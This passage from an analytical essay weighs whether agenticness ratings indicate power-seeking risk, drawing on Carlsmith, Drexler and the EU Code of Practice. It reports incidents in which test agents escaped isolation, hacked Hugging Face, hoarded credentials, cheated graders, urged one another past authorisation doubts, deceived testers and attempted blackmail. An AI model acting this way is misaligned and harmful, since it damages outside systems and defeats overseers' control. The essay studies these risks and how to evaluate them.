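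| Alparslan and colleagues | Stage of training | 25% rose to 46%, then fell to 12% | Consideration of power-seeking options | Imitation of text, unreliable judging |

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills on isolated computers when some of them escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, under weaker safeguards than OpenAI uses for its products. OpenAI had intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they set up a shared message board, divided the work and continued for days.

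Rating the deployment as OpenAI designed it would have been misleading. The agents were supposed to stay in a simulated environment, where the highest possible efficacy rating on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is 3, but they changed other companies' live systems. Ratings based on an agent's permissions assume that it stays within them, but a very capable agent may not.

The incident is also the clearest case so far of behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which suggests they had some understanding of what wider access would bring. They also had considerable hacking ability and could work on a joint project for several days, although they sometimes got in each other's way.

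Most of the agents' effort still seems to have had a narrower purpose. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their answers. OpenAI adds that many already had the correct answers. They kept going because they believed the program would check their method, which it didn't.

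Ambiguous instructions only partly explain the behaviour, because some agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised. One paused for this reason, and another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI lists several causes, including adopting other agents' goals, cheating for reward, communicating without authorisation and persisting on tasks that seemed impossible.

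Agents broke the rules most when they had no honest way to succeed, either because the official route was blocked, as in the office jobs, or because the task was impossible, as in the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Training also contributed. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during an earlier training run, and that the training rewarded them. OLMo's instrumental reasoning, however, declined as reinforcement learning went on. The difference may lie in what earned the reward. An agent with tools can learn that tampering with the grading earns reward, while a model that solves maths problems in text has little opportunity to tamper with it.

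OpenAI had described a separate incident the day before it disclosed this one. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company paused a pre-release model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub.

Anthropic then checked its own tests and disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, as Mousicos (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI：我们黑了不止一家公司，Anthropic：我也是* (2026), attributes the breaches to an isolation failure that gave Claude internet access during a programme of more than 140,000 hacking tests. If so, Claude did not have to break out of its test environment, and it may have mistaken real systems for practice targets. That would be a serious failure of containment but weak evidence of power-seeking. Stanciuc (2026),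 in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that EU investigations of both companies could open as early as December.

Government testers have seen related behaviour in the laboratory. Jungco (2026), in *AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that agents from the same two companies used deception and tried to plant malicious code. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that one agent tried to trick a person into running such code. An agent told to win a hacking exercise might behave this way without having any goal beyond the exercise.

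Further experiments could distinguish between some of these explanations. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes telling the model that OpenAI's researchers will monitor its progress closely. If it then misbehaves less, it probably knew that they would object. Researchers could also give the agents an approved way to report that a task is impossible. Agents that wanted only to finish the task should then mostly stop, while agents that valued access for its own sake would have a reason to keep collecting it.

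## What a high rating is evidence of

After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, it is tempting to reason as follows:

1. This product is agentic.
2. Agentic systems have reasons to seek power.
3. So this product has reasons to seek power.

The word "agentic" means different things in lines 1 and 2. In line 1 it describes a product that finishes complicated jobs with little supervision, which is roughly what the ratings measure. Line 2 is plausible only for systems that plan, understand what power would get them and care about outcomes far enough in the future for power to help. Nobody has shown that line 2 is true if "agentic" has the rating sense in both lines, and the Waymo car is probably a counterexample. If it has the stricter sense in both, a high rating doesn't establish line 1.

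The same change of meaning can produce the opposite mistake:

1. These products are agentic.
2. They have worked for a year without seeking power.
3. So agentic systems have no reason to seek power, and the warnings about them are wrong.

Arguments that agentic AI may seek power are about systems with particular properties, and a system can be rated highly agentic without having them. The arguments give no reason to fear such a system, and its good behaviour is no reason to doubt the arguments.

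The reassuring argument is also weak because a system can have a reason to seek power but no good opportunity, or stronger reasons not to try. A year without observed power-seeking would count against the power-seeking argument only if testers had separately established that the products had the required properties and that power would often have helped those products.

### The two arguments in print

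Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, come close to the alarming version. They define agency as observable behaviour that keeps steering towards a target despite obstacles, and deliberately leave out what happens inside the system. They give increasing customer satisfaction and optimising a manufacturing process as examples of work for an agentic AI, and many products on sale could attempt both. They then write that agency lets systems optimise for their own preservation, but optimising for self-preservation takes much more than the steady behaviour in their definition.

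Grey and Segerie also write that "Agency itself isn't inherently risky", and that the danger comes from combining it with other capabilities, such as situational awareness. Without that context, their earlier statement would be a clear case of the change of meaning. They also supply a missing condition in another passage, where an AI that runs a supply chain "might realize" that dedicated computers and uninterrupted operation would help it. Realising this takes strategic awareness, which a real supply-chain product may not have. Their picture of an agent shows AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo that plans very well but models only the game.

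Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, say more explicitly that we might expect power-seeking from "sufficiently advanced goal-directed AI systems", and that the assumption that AI systems will have goals at all may deserve further scrutiny. They mention Auto-GPT, an assistant that gave ChatGPT internet access and other tools, as an attempt to build in the structure that goals need, but they don't claim that it had goals of the kind the argument requires. They also point out that power has to be useful for the goals future systems actually have, and that these may not be typical of possible goals.

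Gardhouse and colleagues describe both a harmless agent, the Claude that ran a vending-machine business at a loss, and an alarming one, the Claude in Anthropic's blackmail experiment. Both fit their definition of an AI agent, so a reader who saw only one example could easily draw the wrong conclusion about agents in general. Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the losses to uneven competence and the blackmail to a failure to respect limits on how to pursue a goal.

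In a careful version of the reassuring argument, Carlsmith suggested that the lack of planning, strategic awareness or both in the AI systems of 2021 might indicate which systems would matter most economically. This is an inference about what people will build, and it leaves open whether a system with all the required properties would have reasons to seek power.

### Why ratings and properties might go together

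There are reasons to think that highly rated systems will often have the required properties, even though the argument from the rating to those properties is fallacious. Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect developers to build strategically aware planners: they are useful, they may be the easiest systems to build with the available techniques, and they may arise as by-products of making systems more sophisticated.

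Planning is most useful in complicated, unfamiliar settings that leave little room for trial and error, such as launching a product or running a scientific experiment. Carlsmith thinks planning could help even a system that only makes predictions, because such a system has to choose which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

He explains the point about techniques with an analogy. If the cheapest way to make tables uses flammable wood, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Similarly, the cheapest way to automate many jobs may be to train one general planner with a broad picture of how the world works and then adapt it to each job, even if some of the jobs don't need a planner.

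A network trained only to predict text might develop internal planning as a by-product, and its developers might not be able to tell. But Carlsmith gives the most weight to the usefulness of strategically aware planners, and says it would be a substantial source of comfort if they turned out not to be uniquely useful.

These reasons all concern difficult, varied or unfamiliar work. They therefore support a link between the required properties and ratings based on ability, such as goal complexity and adaptability, but not ratings based on permission. If permission and the required properties are correlated, it is probably because customers give the most freedom to the most capable models.

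Carlsmith judged in 2025 that existing AI agents already met many of the agency and motivation prerequisites. This supports the link but limits what a rating can add. If nearly every agent on the market can plan, an assessor can't use a high rating to pick out the ones that plan. Carlsmith found it much less clear that AI agents, even superintelligent ones, would meet the incentive prerequisites by default.

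### Tasks and the abilities they seem to need

Carlsmith also gives a reason to doubt the link. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting that an AI will need the same ability humans use to do a task. People might naturally have expected writing complex code or playing StarCraft to require high-level planning, but by 2021 AI systems did both, and it was unclear whether they planned. People might also have expected driving to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but self-driving cars managed with little of it.

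The agents of late 2026 do longer and less familiar work than those systems did, and it is harder to see how habit alone could be enough for it. But this is another claim that a task requires a particular ability, so we should probably be less confident in it than seems warranted.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) goes further, arguing that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of specialised services. A translation service might need superhuman knowledge of the world, but its job ends once it has translated a text, and it doesn't need to plan for the world's future. He thinks practical tasks in general have natural limits like this. Bales and colleagues cite him for the view that advanced AI without goals, in the relevant sense, is possible and desirable.

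If Drexler is right, a company could combine such services into a product with high ratings even though no part of it had the required properties. Carlsmith replies that modules can plan jointly, as in his example of the automated chief executive, where the company built them to do so. He thinks complex interactions between modules could also produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

Drexler may be right about some collections of services and Carlsmith about others, depending on whether the parts are connected to serve one objective. The chief executive's modules are, whereas a translator, a spam filter and a route-finder in the same phone app are not.

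Modular design also lets people do some of the steps, such as choosing among the plans that the modules propose. Carlsmith sees this as a useful check, although he expects pressure to remove people as they become the slowest part of the system. If the person choosing always accepted the top suggestion, replacing them with a program would make little difference. In 2025 Carlsmith added that breaking agency into modules might make agents safer, and that people could probably get a lot of useful intellectual work from AI systems that lack the dangerous combination of properties.

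### Working out how much a rating tells us

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose that 20% of the AI systems on a regulator's list have strategic awareness. Of those systems, 90% have high ratings. Of the systems without strategic awareness, 50% have high ratings too. The probability that a highly rated system is strategically aware is then

$$P(\text{aware} \mid \text{high}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.18}{0.58} \approx 31\%.$$

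If there are 1,000 systems on the list, 580 have high ratings, and 180 of those are strategically aware. A high rating is evidence of strategic awareness, since it raises the probability from 20% to 31%. But a regulator who assumed that every highly rated system was strategically aware would be wrong about 400 of the 580. A low rating is stronger evidence in this example, because only 20 of the 420 systems with low ratings, about 5%, are strategically aware.

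The result depends on how often systems with strategic awareness get high ratings and how often systems without it do. If strategic awareness is useful for hard jobs, systems that have it should tend to get high ratings, which supports a figure like 90% for the first rate. If a hard job strictly required it, no system without it could earn a high rating for doing that job, and the second rate would fall from 50% to zero. But such claims have a poor record, and collections of services might be highly rated. Both are reasons to expect a second rate well above zero. The table keeps the starting probability at 20% and varies the two rates.

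| Situation | High ratings among aware systems | High ratings among other systems | Probability of awareness if the rating is high | If the rating is low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| Systems seldom do hard jobs without awareness | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Companies sell many aware models as plain chat services | 60% | 50% | 23% | 17% |
| Permission settings alone determine the rating, and customers ignore ability | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

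Four high ratings count as four separate pieces of evidence for strategic awareness only if the ratings are independent of each other, both among systems with strategic awareness and among systems without it. In the original example, a high rating multiplies the odds of awareness by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so four independent high ratings would raise the odds from 1:4 to about 2.6:1, a probability of 72%. In practice, a better model will usually raise the ratings for goal complexity and generality together. If all four ratings always rose and fell together, the probability would be 31%, the same as after one high rating.

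None of these figures is the probability that a system will seek power. A strategically aware system might lack several of the other properties on Carlsmith's list, or have no incentive to seek power.

### Data that would replace the invented numbers

To estimate the real rates, researchers would need a random sample of deployed systems. One team would rate the systems, and another would test them for strategic awareness without seeing the ratings. The testers could give each agent the form for requesting a larger machine and compare how often it asks when the machine would help and when it wouldn't.

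The sample would have to be fairly large. Pinning down a rate of 90% to within ten percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.1^2} \approx 35$$

systems that have the property. If only 20% of systems have it, the researchers would have to test about 175. The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index lists 30 agents, and at that rate only about six of them would have it.

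Several agents built on the same model would also be weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated agents. The rates could differ between driving systems and language-model agents, so researchers should report them separately. New models could soon make the figures out of date. Errors in the test would matter too, especially if some models recognised it as a test.

This work would be worthwhile for screening thousands of ordinary products, but for the few most advanced models, testing each one directly would be simpler.

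### Capabilities, propensities and affordances in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers companies a voluntary way to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. According to the chairs' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the safety chapter's drafters assumed that the strictest duties would apply to only about five to 15 companies.

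Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to consider an AI model's capabilities, propensities and affordances separately when they look for sources of serious risk. Capabilities include hacking, persuading people and planning far ahead. Propensities include making things up and colluding with other AI systems. Affordances include access to tools and computing power. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as broader than companies' existing practice.

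These headings separate two things that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale combines. In the Code, the ability to operate autonomously is a capability, and the degree of autonomy people allow is an affordance. A company that describes its model under these headings can't easily present a permission setting as a finding about the model.

The European Commission says that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term for different kinds of thing. But it adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether the model counts as posing systemic risk and so faces stricter duties. EU law can therefore sensibly use something like an agenticness rating, though it is weak evidence, to choose which models to examine, and then rely on direct tests of those models.

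The Code's lists cover more of Carlsmith's conditions than any of the rating scales do, but some gaps remain.

| Condition | Closest item in the Code | What the item leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Hacking, persuasion and automating AI research (capabilities) | Little, though the list sets no threshold such as the best humans |
| Planning ability | Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising (capability) | Little |
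| Planning-driven behaviour | "Goal-pursuing" (propensity) | Whether the behaviour comes from a plan or a habit |
| Strategic awareness | Self-reasoning (capability) | Whether the model understands what power would bring and uses this in its plans |
| Problematic objectives | Misalignment with human intent or values (propensity) | Little |
| Coherent execution | Lack of performance reliability (propensity) | Whether the model would stick to a plan that nobody assigned |
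| Consideration of power-seeking options | "Power-seeking" (propensity) | Plans the model considers but rejects |
| Adequate time horizon | None | How far ahead the model cares about outcomes |
| Favourable incentives | Tools, computing power and human oversight (affordances) | How the model weighs its options |

Because the Code mentions long-horizon planning, it is easy to overlook that it omits how far into the future a model's concerns extend. A model could have the ability to plan a ten-year building project without caring about anything beyond its current answer. The Code's lists are explicitly not exhaustive, so a company may add this condition or any other. Companies must also work out scenarios in which a risk could materialise, and a careful scenario for loss of control would have to consider why the model would want more power.

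Every signatory has to assess the risk of loss of control. Each company must define measurable tiers for this risk based on capabilities, and may also take propensities into account. So two equally capable models could be in the same tier even if one resisted shutdown far more often. The company would still have to consider that difference before deciding that the overall risk was acceptable.

One reason to base the tiers on capabilities is that they limit how much damage a model could do. Another is that a model might hide a bad tendency during testing, but it can hide its abilities too, and the Code requires evaluators to minimise the risk of such deception.

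Another rule could let an unusual propensity go unnoticed. A company doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the model must score at most negligibly higher on quick benchmarks and have no known differences likely to increase the risk materially. A model with an unusual propensity could meet both conditions if nobody had tested for that propensity.

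The safety chapter also applies to companies that provide models, not to those that build or run products with them. Evaluators should test the model with equivalents of the software and tools that customers are likely to add, but they can't test every setting that an administrator at the bank might choose. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that model providers can't fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone has built a particular agent and connected it to particular tools.

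Evaluators could measure some of what the lists leave out. The Code calls for giving them access, where appropriate, to a model's internal activity and written reasoning, and suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. To learn about a model's time horizon, for example, they could make it two offers of extra computing power, one arriving during its task and the other a week after the task ends. A model whose only goal is to complete the task has a reason to accept the early offer but not the late one. A model that accepted both might have a goal beyond the task, or it might accept any offer, so the evaluators would also need to offer it something useless.
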